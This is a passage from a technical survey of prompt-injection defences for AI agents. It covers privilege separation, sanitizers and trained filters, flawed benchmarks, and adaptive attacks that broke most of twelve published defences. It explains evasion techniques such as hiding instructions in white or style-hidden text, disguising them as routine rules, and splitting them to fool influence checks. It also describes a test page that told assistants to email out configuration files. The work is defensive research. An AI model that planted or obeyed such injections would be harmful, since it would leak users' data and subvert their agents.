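Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested a reading model restricted to returning numbers, yes or no, and choices from a fixed list. They also limited the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could encode text. In a shopping agent, the reading model gave each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The two scores allow 121 combinations, or just under 7 bits per review. The main model received the median scores, so one dishonest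 review would usually make little difference, but a seller who wrote most of the reviews could still control the result.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

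The bug-fixing agent lost the most because its main model received only categories, file names and line numbers, without the explanations that matter in bug reports. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop an attacker from supplying misleading answers, which they did not count as prompt injection.

### What the proofs guarantee

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof-checking program to establish which of these designs leak private data. The proofs compare an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan but never obeys injected text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not also learn from the reference agent.

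The plain dual-model pattern fails this test. In Dongol's example, the plan gives the reading model both the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, asks it to draft a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. Instructions injected through the email make the model quote the notes in its reply. Tags like CaMeL's would mark the reply as derived from private notes, and the system would block it however the reading model behaves. But the system would also block a reply that reveals nothing from the notes.

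Even when data is tagged, a plan can leak information if it makes a choice based on the reading model's answer. For example, a plan might send the attacker a 1 if the model answers one way and a 0 if it answers the other. Both digits are public, so both pass the check, but the attacker can learn one bit about the notes by seeing which digit arrives. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this channel, which Dongol did not model. Costa and colleagues say FIDES restricts direct flows of data but not indirect ones like this, because blocking them all would rule out too many useful tool calls.

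These leaks all depend on giving the reading model private data along with hostile text, so developers need to restrict what goes into it as well as what comes out. Developers also need to limit page requests. In another of Dongol's examples, an injected program reveals a secret by which of two pages it requests from the attacker's server.

### Security and task completion on benchmarks

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. The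 paper also reports that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

In tests of FIDES, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent running GPT-4o. With its rules switched off, FIDES relied on variables alone and allowed 21, because the main model sometimes opened them. With the rules on, it allowed none.

Costa and colleagues reached that zero by reclassifying three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successes, after inspecting them. Their reasons for setting aside such cases included that the policy had permitted the action or that the attack had only altered text. They also labeled a data field as untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack on it, which guaranteed correct labels for these attacks. The version they tested left out restricted answers, which most of the tasks did not need.

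Security was expensive in completed tasks. The table shows results without attacks, using GPT-4o:

| Tasks | Undefended | Labels and rules only | FIDES | Share whose plan depends on data read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four groups, completion fell from about 84% to 50%. Adding variables to the labels and rules helped in every group except travel, where the rules rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score on travel rose from 41% to 68%. These models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

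The designs can also cost more to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared them on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer, with up to five attempts at each. Model fees came to $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

### Plans that depend on the page

Better models will not recover all the lost tasks, because some fail when the rules work as intended. Many banking tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the agent reads the file, FIDES blocks the payment because it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one.

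CaMeL is stricter because its main model finishes the program before anything reads the page. The program can include choices the model anticipated, but the model can't add a step in response to something unexpected. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, picked out six open-ended AgentDojo tasks that may need tools nobody planned for. CaMeL completed none of them, and DRIFT completed 17.8%.

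*AgentDyn* (2026) is a harder benchmark with 60 open-ended tasks involving software projects, shopping and daily life. The paper found that nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks struggled on it. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed no tasks on this benchmark and allowed no successful attacks, with every model tested. Since CaMeL completed no tasks, the lack of successful attacks is little evidence of security. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own *AgentDyn* tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks.

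Small models may be unable to do the planning at all. *CapLite* (2026) reports a case in which CaMeL called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 30 times without running a single tool, even though there was no attack.

Many defences besides CaMeL have this problem. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 works, concluded that most defences cannot support tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Web research consists largely of such steps, because the page an agent has just read often determines which link it should open next.

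### Recovering autonomy

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing task completion is unfair to these systems. Many deployed agents ask a person to approve consequential actions, whereas benchmarks let an undefended agent act without asking. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule. The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed.

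They then built Prudentia, which extends FIDES by giving the main model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Before opening an untrusted variable, the model must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

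With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES, 35.5% for an agent with labels but no variables, and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across successful tasks, compared with 37 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

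Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which agents browse simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. None succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user tasks only involved commenting on a post or upvoting it, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

The AgentDojo results rest on the assumption that people approve the right things. That assumption matters more with endorsement, which passes the whole text to the main model as trusted. A resident who endorsed the council's page after looking at it in a browser would also endorse the hidden block.

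### The June 2026 adaptive evaluation

The benchmark attacks described so far were mostly written without a particular defence in mind. Narisetty and colleagues set out to test defences that enforce rules outside the model against an adaptive attack. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on this principle.

They tested only one system, Progent, which has no reading model. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, much like a reference monitor. But a language model writes those rules and can widen them after reading a tool's output. The adaptive attack therefore presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step in an attempt to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

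A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as both the agent and the rule writer. The researchers took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups, paired each one with every planted attack in its group, and ran the whole test three times.

| Attack success rate | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
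| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most attacks, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low figure could reflect a weak attack. In banking, the adaptive attack's success rate was 1.8 percentage points higher than the standard attack's. They dismiss this rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either standard deviation they report (0.7 and 1.3). They tried one handwritten attack and no automated optimisation, and did not test attacks that use only tools the rules already allow.

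The defence also reduced task completion under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

Progent's protection mostly held, but some attacks succeeded in both defended conditions, so the experiment does not demonstrate a guarantee. The researchers did not run CaMeL or FIDES, whose guarantees still rest on proofs and design arguments that assume correct labels and policies. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect leaks from it, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger. They also note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. A developer who forgot to label the output of a web fetching tool would therefore let every page through as trusted text.

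## Experiments on sanitizers, with fixed and with adaptive attacks

A sanitizer is easier than CaMeL or FIDES to add to an existing agent, because it changes only the text a tool returns, not how the agent plans. But it has no security proof, so developers have to measure its protection by attacking it.

### How an injection benchmark works

Most of these measurements use AgentDojo, as the tests of CaMeL and FIDES did. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments, each with data, such as an inbox and a calendar, and tools that read or change the data. A test case combines a user task, such as paying the bill in a certain file, with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The injection task reaches the agent inside text that a stranger could plausibly have written, such as an email or a web page.

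The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The first version had 629 pairs: 40 × 6 = 240 for office work, 21 × 5 = 105 for Slack, 20 × 7 = 140 for travel and 16 × 9 = 144 for banking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the number is now above 900.

After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and what changed in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model do the scoring, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well. Besides the attack success rate, they report two figures:

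- **Task completion without attacks** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- **Task completion under attack** is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

These two figures are necessary because a defence that deletes every page would have an attack success rate of zero.

An attack's success depends heavily on the planted text. One standard wording succeeded against GPT-4o 45.8% of the time, but only 23.7% when it addressed the model as Claude. In the Slack environment, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads, attacks succeeded 92% of the time. One travel attack, which required two unrelated actions, never succeeded. For these reasons, Debenedetti and colleagues expected researchers to write new attacks against each new defence, and did not want AgentDojo to become a fixed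 set.

### The firewall study

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple filters, which it calls firewalls. Each is a language model with a fixed prompt and no special training.

The Minimizer works on outgoing tool calls. It receives the user's task, a description of the tool and the arguments the agent is about to send, and removes private information the tool doesn't need. In the council example, it should strip the resident's phone number from the attacker's address, because looking up a collection day doesn't require a phone number.

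The Sanitizer receives the user's task and the incoming tool output, and rewrites the output without the suspected instructions. This makes it similar to a reading model. Because it also has the resident's question, it can judge whether an instruction on the page has anything to do with bins. The drawback is that whoever runs the Sanitizer receives the question too.

The table shows the Sanitizer's results on four benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the main model:

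| Benchmark | Tasks completed, no attack: undefended | With Sanitizer | Tasks completed under attack: undefended | With Sanitizer | Attack success: undefended | With Sanitizer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | 83.0% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 72.8% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 63.4% | 68.8% | 16.3% |
| InjecAgent | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | 8.3% | 0.3% |
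| τ-bench | 51.7% | 59.1% | 47.4% | 63.9% | 56.1% | 0% |

In their abstract, Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe this as "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, but 16.3% of attacks on Agent Security Bench still succeeded. They attribute these successes to attacker's tools that do harmless things or return harmless-looking text. The Sanitizer then has nothing to remove, they explain, but the benchmark counts any use of these tools as a successful attack.

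When there were no attacks, adding the Sanitizer lowered task completion on AgentDojo by nine percentage points. Nine user tasks repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer in place. The researchers attributed seven of these failures to the agent's own mistakes and two to missing text. For comparison, they cite published results in which CaMeL completed 53.6% of the tasks and also let no attacks succeed.

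The Minimizer was less useful in these tests. On its own it cut attack success on AgentDojo to 18.2%, and combining it with the Sanitizer reduced task completion to 58.4%. The Sanitizer alone had already cut attack success to zero, so the test gives little evidence of how much the Minimizer would help when the Sanitizer misses something.

The Sanitizer takes fairly little compute. The agent used about half as many input tokens as it did without a defence but 2.67 times as many output tokens, presumably because the Sanitizer writes out each result again. A full run on the banking and Slack tasks under attack took 3,348 seconds, compared with 8,417 for CaMeL. The choice of model for the Sanitizer mattered little. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report on their project page that attack success was 0.02% with GPT-4o as the Sanitizer, 0.62% with GPT-4-turbo and 0.68% with Llama 3.3 70B.

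### Flawed benchmarks and weak attacks

When such a simple method gets near-perfect scores, the tests may be too easy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found errors in the benchmarks that distorted the results in both directions.

In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it was supposed to pay. The agent then failed the task even if it ignored the attack. One check required the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent failed if it sent the right summary and then a second message. After the researchers fixed such cases, undefended GPT-4o completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%. Some of the harm that earlier studies attributed to attacks therefore came from flaws in the benchmark.

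Agent Security Bench had a worse problem, because it added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, and then counted their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A model that called every available tool also got full marks for task completion. InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion at all. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using scores from either benchmark.

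They also considered the attacks too weak, because many rely on obvious formatting or stock phrases. To test this, they attacked the Slack environment in three stages, moving to the next only when the previous one failed. The first stage used a standard AgentDojo attack. The second used seven templates that disguised the injection as harmless information from a trusted source. In the third, a language model told about the defence revised its text over ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback.

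| Defence | Success at stage 1 | Added at stage 2 | Added at stage 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor also uses a language model, but only to find suspicious passages, which ordinary code then deletes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the whole output, so it depends less on recognising particular phrases. A disguised instruction can also disappear in the rewriting because it is irrelevant to the user's task. But the success rate of attacks on the same Sanitizer rose from zero to 30% once the attacker had ten rounds to adapt.

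### Parsing results into expected fields

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a sanitizer meant to be more selective. Its premise is that tools usually return far more than the agent needs. Before a tool runs, the system asks a language model what data it expects, in which format and within what limits. The model then extracts only that data from the result. For the council's page, it might expect one weekday and discard everything else, including the hidden block.

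This resembles the restricted answers that Jacob and colleagues tested, except that a language model both chooses the format and applies it. An attacker who misleads the model can therefore get other text through.

Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need a long passage of text. For these, the system has a second step, in which it gives the passage to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the system has the model remove the words that prompted the call.

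With both steps, average attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 1% for each of three open-weight models. Task completion was only moderate compared with other defences. The researchers tested three well-known attack wordings but none designed to get past their own checks. The second step looks especially vulnerable to such an attack, because it relies on a passage behaving the same way in the trial as in the real task.

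### Trained filters

A general-purpose model that follows instructions is a risky choice for a sanitizer because the page may contain instructions for the sanitizer too. For this reason, *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model that cannot follow instructions. The model has 279 million parameters and only classifies whether each token is part of an instruction to an AI system. The sanitizer deletes the tokens classified as instructions and passes on the rest. It should therefore keep a council's request to residents to put their bins out by seven, but delete a request to an AI agent to search the mailbox.

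The researchers trained one version entirely on harmless examples of instructions. Their reasoning was that an attack is one kind of instruction to an AI system, so a filter that removes all such instructions doesn't have to recognise malice. For comparison they trained a similar filter to find only malicious text. They also tested a detector that blocks the agent entirely when it suspects an attack. The CommandSans figures below are for a second version, whose training data also included planted attacks:

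| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed, no attack | GPT-4o: attack success | Claude Sonnet 3.7: tasks completed, no attack | Claude Sonnet 3.7: attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 69.1% | 34.7% | 88.7% | 5.0% |
| Blocking detector | 7.2% | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Filter for malicious text | 79.4% | 21.9% | 86.6% | 5.0% |
| CommandSans | 77.3% | 3.5% | 84.5% | 0.7% |

The blocking detector stopped every attack but also prevented nearly all of the work. The filter for malicious text made no difference to Claude, whereas CommandSans stopped most of the few attacks that had still worked. However, an attacker can often get the action they want without writing anything that looks like a command, for instance by stating a false rule as a fact. *PARSE* (2026), which presents a rival sanitizer, points out that nobody appears to have tested CommandSans on such attacks.

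DataFilter, a larger trained filter, is a language model that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on pairs of original and cleaned text in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. It receives the user's request as well as the data, so it can keep a to-do list the user has asked about and remove commands unrelated to the request. Averaged over three benchmarks, it reduced attack success from over 40% to about 2%, and task performance fell by about 1%. For each benchmark, the researchers counted only the most successful of several attack wordings, which makes the test somewhat harder.

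DataFilter's developers did not test it against algorithmically optimised attacks, and they accept that the most sophisticated attackers can probably defeat it, like every other existing defence. They have also released the model publicly, so any developer can use it, but attackers can practise on their own copy as often as necessary.

### Sanitizing only when the page seems to be in control

All these sanitizers process every page, although most pages are harmless. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, wait until the agent proposes a consequential action, such as sending a message or changing a file. Their system then estimates whether the user's request or some piece of untrusted text is driving the proposal. It removes one part of the context at a time and calculates how much less likely the tool call becomes:

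influence of X = [log P(call, given everything) − log P(call, given everything except X)] ÷ number of tokens in the call

Suppose the resident's assistant proposes a 20-token call that would send the phone number to the attacker, and the call has a log-probability of −4. Removing the resident's request lowers this to −6, so the request has an influence of 2/20 = 0.1. Removing the council's page lowers it to −44, so the page has an influence of 40/20 = 2. Because the page has more influence than the request, the system sanitizes the page and makes the agent decide again. For a legitimate reminder about bin day, the influences might be 1.5 for the request and 0.3 for the page, and the call would go ahead. A more cautious operator can set a margin so that the system also sanitizes pages whose influence is close to the request's.

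Cleaning the page may not be enough if the agent has already adopted the attacker's plan in its written reasoning. The system therefore also replaces the reasoning that followed the suspicious text with a placeholder. Across the main models and attacks tested on AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 0.29% with this step and 1.75% without it.

Kim and colleagues derive a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds over T steps when m malicious actions are available:

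P(success) ≤ T × m × e^−(β + γ)

Here β measures how strongly the model prefers the correct action to any malicious one when it sees no untrusted text, and γ measures how much the sanitized text strengthens that preference. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.23%. But the proof can't show that sanitizing works, because it already assumes this by taking γ to be positive.

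In DoomArena, a harder test, an attacking model read a customer's conversation with a retail agent and planted tailored instructions in the product catalogue. Without a defence, 88.9% of the attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. CausalArmor reduced this to 3.7%, but task completion without attacks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and the agent took 1.38 times as long. The attacking model adapted to the conversation but not to CausalArmor, and adapting to the defence would have tested it more severely.

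Such an attacker could tune text against a copy of the model that CausalArmor uses to calculate the probabilities in the formula. This is a smaller open model, because commercial models often don't provide those probabilities. Kim and colleagues advise operators to keep the choice of model secret. They also warn that an attacker could spread the instructions over several pieces of text so that no single piece outweighs the user's request. The system examines only consequential actions, so a page that gives the wrong collection day would not trigger it.

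### When the task depends on instructions in the text

Removing every instruction works only if the agent never needs one. Agents often do need the instructions in software documentation, whose main purpose is to tell the reader what to do. *StepGuard* (2026) notes that AgentDyn, which nearly all defences struggled with, includes helpful instructions from third parties.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *No More, No Less*. They started with 89 tasks that an agent performs on the command line, such as repairing a database. They removed essential information from each user request until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer complete the task, then put that information somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a file. The agent should follow this cue and ignore a distractor placed next to it, which is a plausible but unnecessary instruction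 such as saving the operating system's kernel version to a file.

Cue use, U, is the share of tasks the agent completed after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could do from the full request. Distraction resistance, R, is the share of the distractors it saw that it ignored. The task alignment score is U × R. GPT-5.5 used cues well but obeyed most distractors, so it scored 0.85 × 0.27 ≈ 0.23. Opus 4.7 scored 0.77 × 0.94 ≈ 0.72.

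The researchers then tested six defences, including the firewall of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, on three weaker agents. All six made agents obey fewer distractors but also complete fewer tasks. The effect was clearest with SIC, another sanitizer that uses a language model. With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, SIC reduced the share of distractors obeyed from 65% to 3%, but it also removed the cues, and the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%.

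Task Shield, which has the main model judge whether an instruction serves the user's goal, did much better with GPT-5.4 mini. The agent obeyed only 7% of distractors and still completed 33% of tasks. But Task Shield worked less well with the other two agents, presumably because they were worse at judging this.

The distractors were harmless, so obeying one is not the same as falling for an attack. The cues were also unusually important, because every task was impossible without one. A sanitizer would hinder an agent looking up bin collections much less, but the results suggest it could block most of the work of an agent following an installation guide. That would be hard to predict from the AgentDojo scores.

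### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

The strongest attack on a sanitizer so far has been the ten-round test that Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran on their own defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried much harder to break other people's defences. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

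For each of 12 defences, the researchers chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work. Each automated method repeatedly proposes a text, observes how the defended system responds and uses the result to improve the next proposal. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers | above 95% |
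| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised defensive prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model against known attacks | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | detect attacks with a separate model | above 90% each |
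| PIGuard | detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | every case tested |
| MELON | runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Ten of the 12 defences address prompt injection, while RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address users who try to misuse a model themselves. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success close to zero. AgentDojo's fixed attacks, for example, succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues also bypassed each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time.

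People did even better than the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario.

None of the 12 defences is a sanitizer that rewrites text, so these rates don't apply directly to the firewall, DataFilter or CommandSans. The detectors are the most similar, because a sanitizer also has to distinguish hostile text from harmless text. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office rules. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors could not flag them without also flagging far more harmless text, and sanitizers face the same trade-off. MELON's failure is relevant to tool-result parsing because both rely on a trial run, and the successful attacks on MELON used text that behaved differently in the trial.

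The experiments also favoured the attacker. The automated attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all and did not estimate how often ordinary criminals would succeed. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

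### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their Sanitizer on 949 AgentDojo cases, but that number overstates the variety of attacks. Although the cases differ in the user's task and the attacker's goal, they all use one standard way of wording the injection, so a sanitizer that recognises the wording can pass all of them.

If the 949 cases had been independent random samples of real attacks, zero successes would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate was below about 0.3% (3/949). But attackers try things until something works and then use it everywhere. They care about the success rate of the best attack they can find, which can be far higher than the average over a benchmark of old attacks.

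The developers of a defence also know the standard attacks, and may train on similar examples or adjust a prompt until the benchmark score improves. Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They argue, as Anderson did about tiger teams, that failed attacks cannot prove a defence robust.

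### One attempt and a hundred

Even in a fair test, an attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Gray Swan's benchmarks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1%, this gives 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. The measured figure is lower than 9.5% because attempts are not independent, and perhaps also because 0.1% is rounded. Some scenarios may resist every attack while others are weak. For example, the figures would fit if about 7% of scenarios were breakable and each attempt on one of those succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Further attempts would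 then never raise the total above 7%. The single-attempt rate is not enough to determine which pattern holds, so testers have to measure repeated attempts directly.

Newer models do better, although the tests differ. The 2.0% reported earlier for Claude Opus 5, for example, was the rate after 15 attempts.

Attackers on the web can easily make many attempts. They can edit a page every day, or use their own account to practise on the same commercial model before publishing anything. If they also know which sanitizer filters the model's input, they can practise against both.

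### How much a sanitizer adds to a resistant model

As the main model improves, a sanitizer has fewer attacks left to stop. In Das and colleagues' tests, CommandSans prevented about 31 successful attacks per 100 attempts against GPT-4o but only about 4 against Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ClawGuard* that five recent models resisted at least 92.78% of injections in web and local content without any defence. Their system, which mainly checks tool calls against rules the user has confirmed, raised this to 100%. All these rates come from existing benchmarks, so a defence would probably have more attacks to stop if the attacker adapted.

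The damage a sanitizer does doesn't shrink in the same way, because it can spoil harmless pages however good the main model is. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, each involving one page, and one page in 10,000 is hostile. Suppose also that the sanitizer stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and causes 1% of all tasks to fail, roughly the loss Wang and colleagues report for DataFilter.

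| Attack success against the main model | Successful attacks without sanitizer | Attacks prevented | Extra failed tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50 | 45 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 5 | 4.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 10,000 |

With the weakest model, the sanitizer is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 220 times as much harm as a failed task. At 5%, the threshold is about 2,200, and at 0.1% it is about 110,000. The harm from an attack on an agent that can pay invoices might well exceed the second threshold, while the harm from an attack on one that only looks up collection days probably wouldn't exceed the first. Selective sanitizing changes the calculation, since CausalArmor does not sanitize most harmless pages.

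The 90% catch rate is the least certain of these assumptions. It should refer to attacks that would have fooled the main model, but benchmarks mostly measure how well sanitizers remove attacks that strong models already ignore. An injection that fools a current model is likely to be subtle, and a smaller or cheaper sanitizer may well miss it too. In the middle row, a sanitizer that caught only 20% of such attacks would prevent one attack instead of 4.5.

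A strong main model may also be better placed than a sanitizer to decide which instructions matter. In the command-line tests by Mavali and colleagues, Opus 4.7 with no added defence ignored 94% of the distractors and still followed most of the cues. Its context contained the whole task, including its earlier attempts, while a sanitizer typically receives much less.

Anthropic nevertheless argues that defences within the model aren't enough on their own, because they will never be completely effective. In Claude Code and Cowork, the company's desktop agent, proxies can inspect what a tool returns before the main model reads it, and Anthropic says a small, fast model is enough for this. It accepts the delay from inspection because an attack can be hard to find afterwards. If a poisoned result steers the agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

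## Experiments on text extraction, previews and summaries

Most intermediaries alter a page even when they aren't set up to detect attacks. They turn its code into plain text, cut it down to a preview or have a model summarise it, usually to save tokens. Each step discards part of the page, which may include an attack or the answer the user wanted.

### From HTML to plain text

HTML, the code that makes up a web page, wraps text in tags that mark it as a paragraph, a heading or a table cell. A browser reads the tags and the style rules, which set colours and positions and can hide an element. A simple text extractor keeps the words between the tags and discards the tags and style rules. It also discards comments (notes developers leave in the code) and attributes (settings inside a tag, such as the alternative text that describes an image to blind users).

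A hidden block survives extraction because only a style rule hides it. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, lists several such tricks, including text in the background colour, transparent text, text behind an image and text placed far outside the visible page. A real browser can leave out elements that a style rule switches off, but it still treats white text on a white background as displayed.

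The main model then receives no styling that would show a passage was hidden. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Raw* found no style rules in the tool's output in any of its tests.

Some extractors are designed to keep only a page's main text. According to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), one of these, jusText, splits the page into blocks and classifies each by features such as its length and its share of links. It favours full sentences, whereas another, Trafilatura, is designed to keep lists and tables too. jusText is therefore more likely to remove a council's table of collection days than an attacker's well-written paragraph.

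The choice of extractor can determine whether a model receives any text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three extractors on 2,000 pages that contained only a title, metadata and links. Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of them, while the other two kept the text of the links. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that an agent reading a raw file without extraction also receives the comments in it, which GitHub never displays.

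### Saxton's council page

In September 2026 Saxton published an invented council page about bin collections and put six instructions for AI assistants in it. One told the assistant to send his configuration files to an external email address, and another to say that the £52 subscription was free. The other four called for a new file, a new task, a shell command and a second agent. Five were invisible to an ordinary visitor, and extraction removed two of those:

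| Where the instruction was | Visible to a person | Reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the code | no | no |
| Alternative text of an image | no | no |
| Block switched off by a style rule | no | yes |
| White text on white | no | yes |
| Element one pixel in size | no | yes |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | yes | yes |

Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. All three gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

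The extraction result follows from how extractors work, so it probably applies widely. The models' behaviour is much weaker evidence, because one person wrote the attacks, ran the system and judged the outcome. If he asked once by each route, three safe runs are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. Most of his instructions were also unrelated to bins and so easy to recognise, whereas the hidden problem in Howard's quiz fitted the assignment.

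Once any part of Saxton's system has read a page, a program outside the model blocks that part from writing, sending or running anything, so he does not rely on the models' refusals. This block resembles a coarse version of the integrity rule in FIDES.

### Larger tests of page formats

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested whether the format of a page affects whether models obey injections in it. They took pages with 100 different injections from real websites, gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The last column below shows their rates recalculated without the failed runs, most of which failed because the page was too long for the model.

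| What the model received | Followed the injection | Run failed | Followed, excluding failed runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
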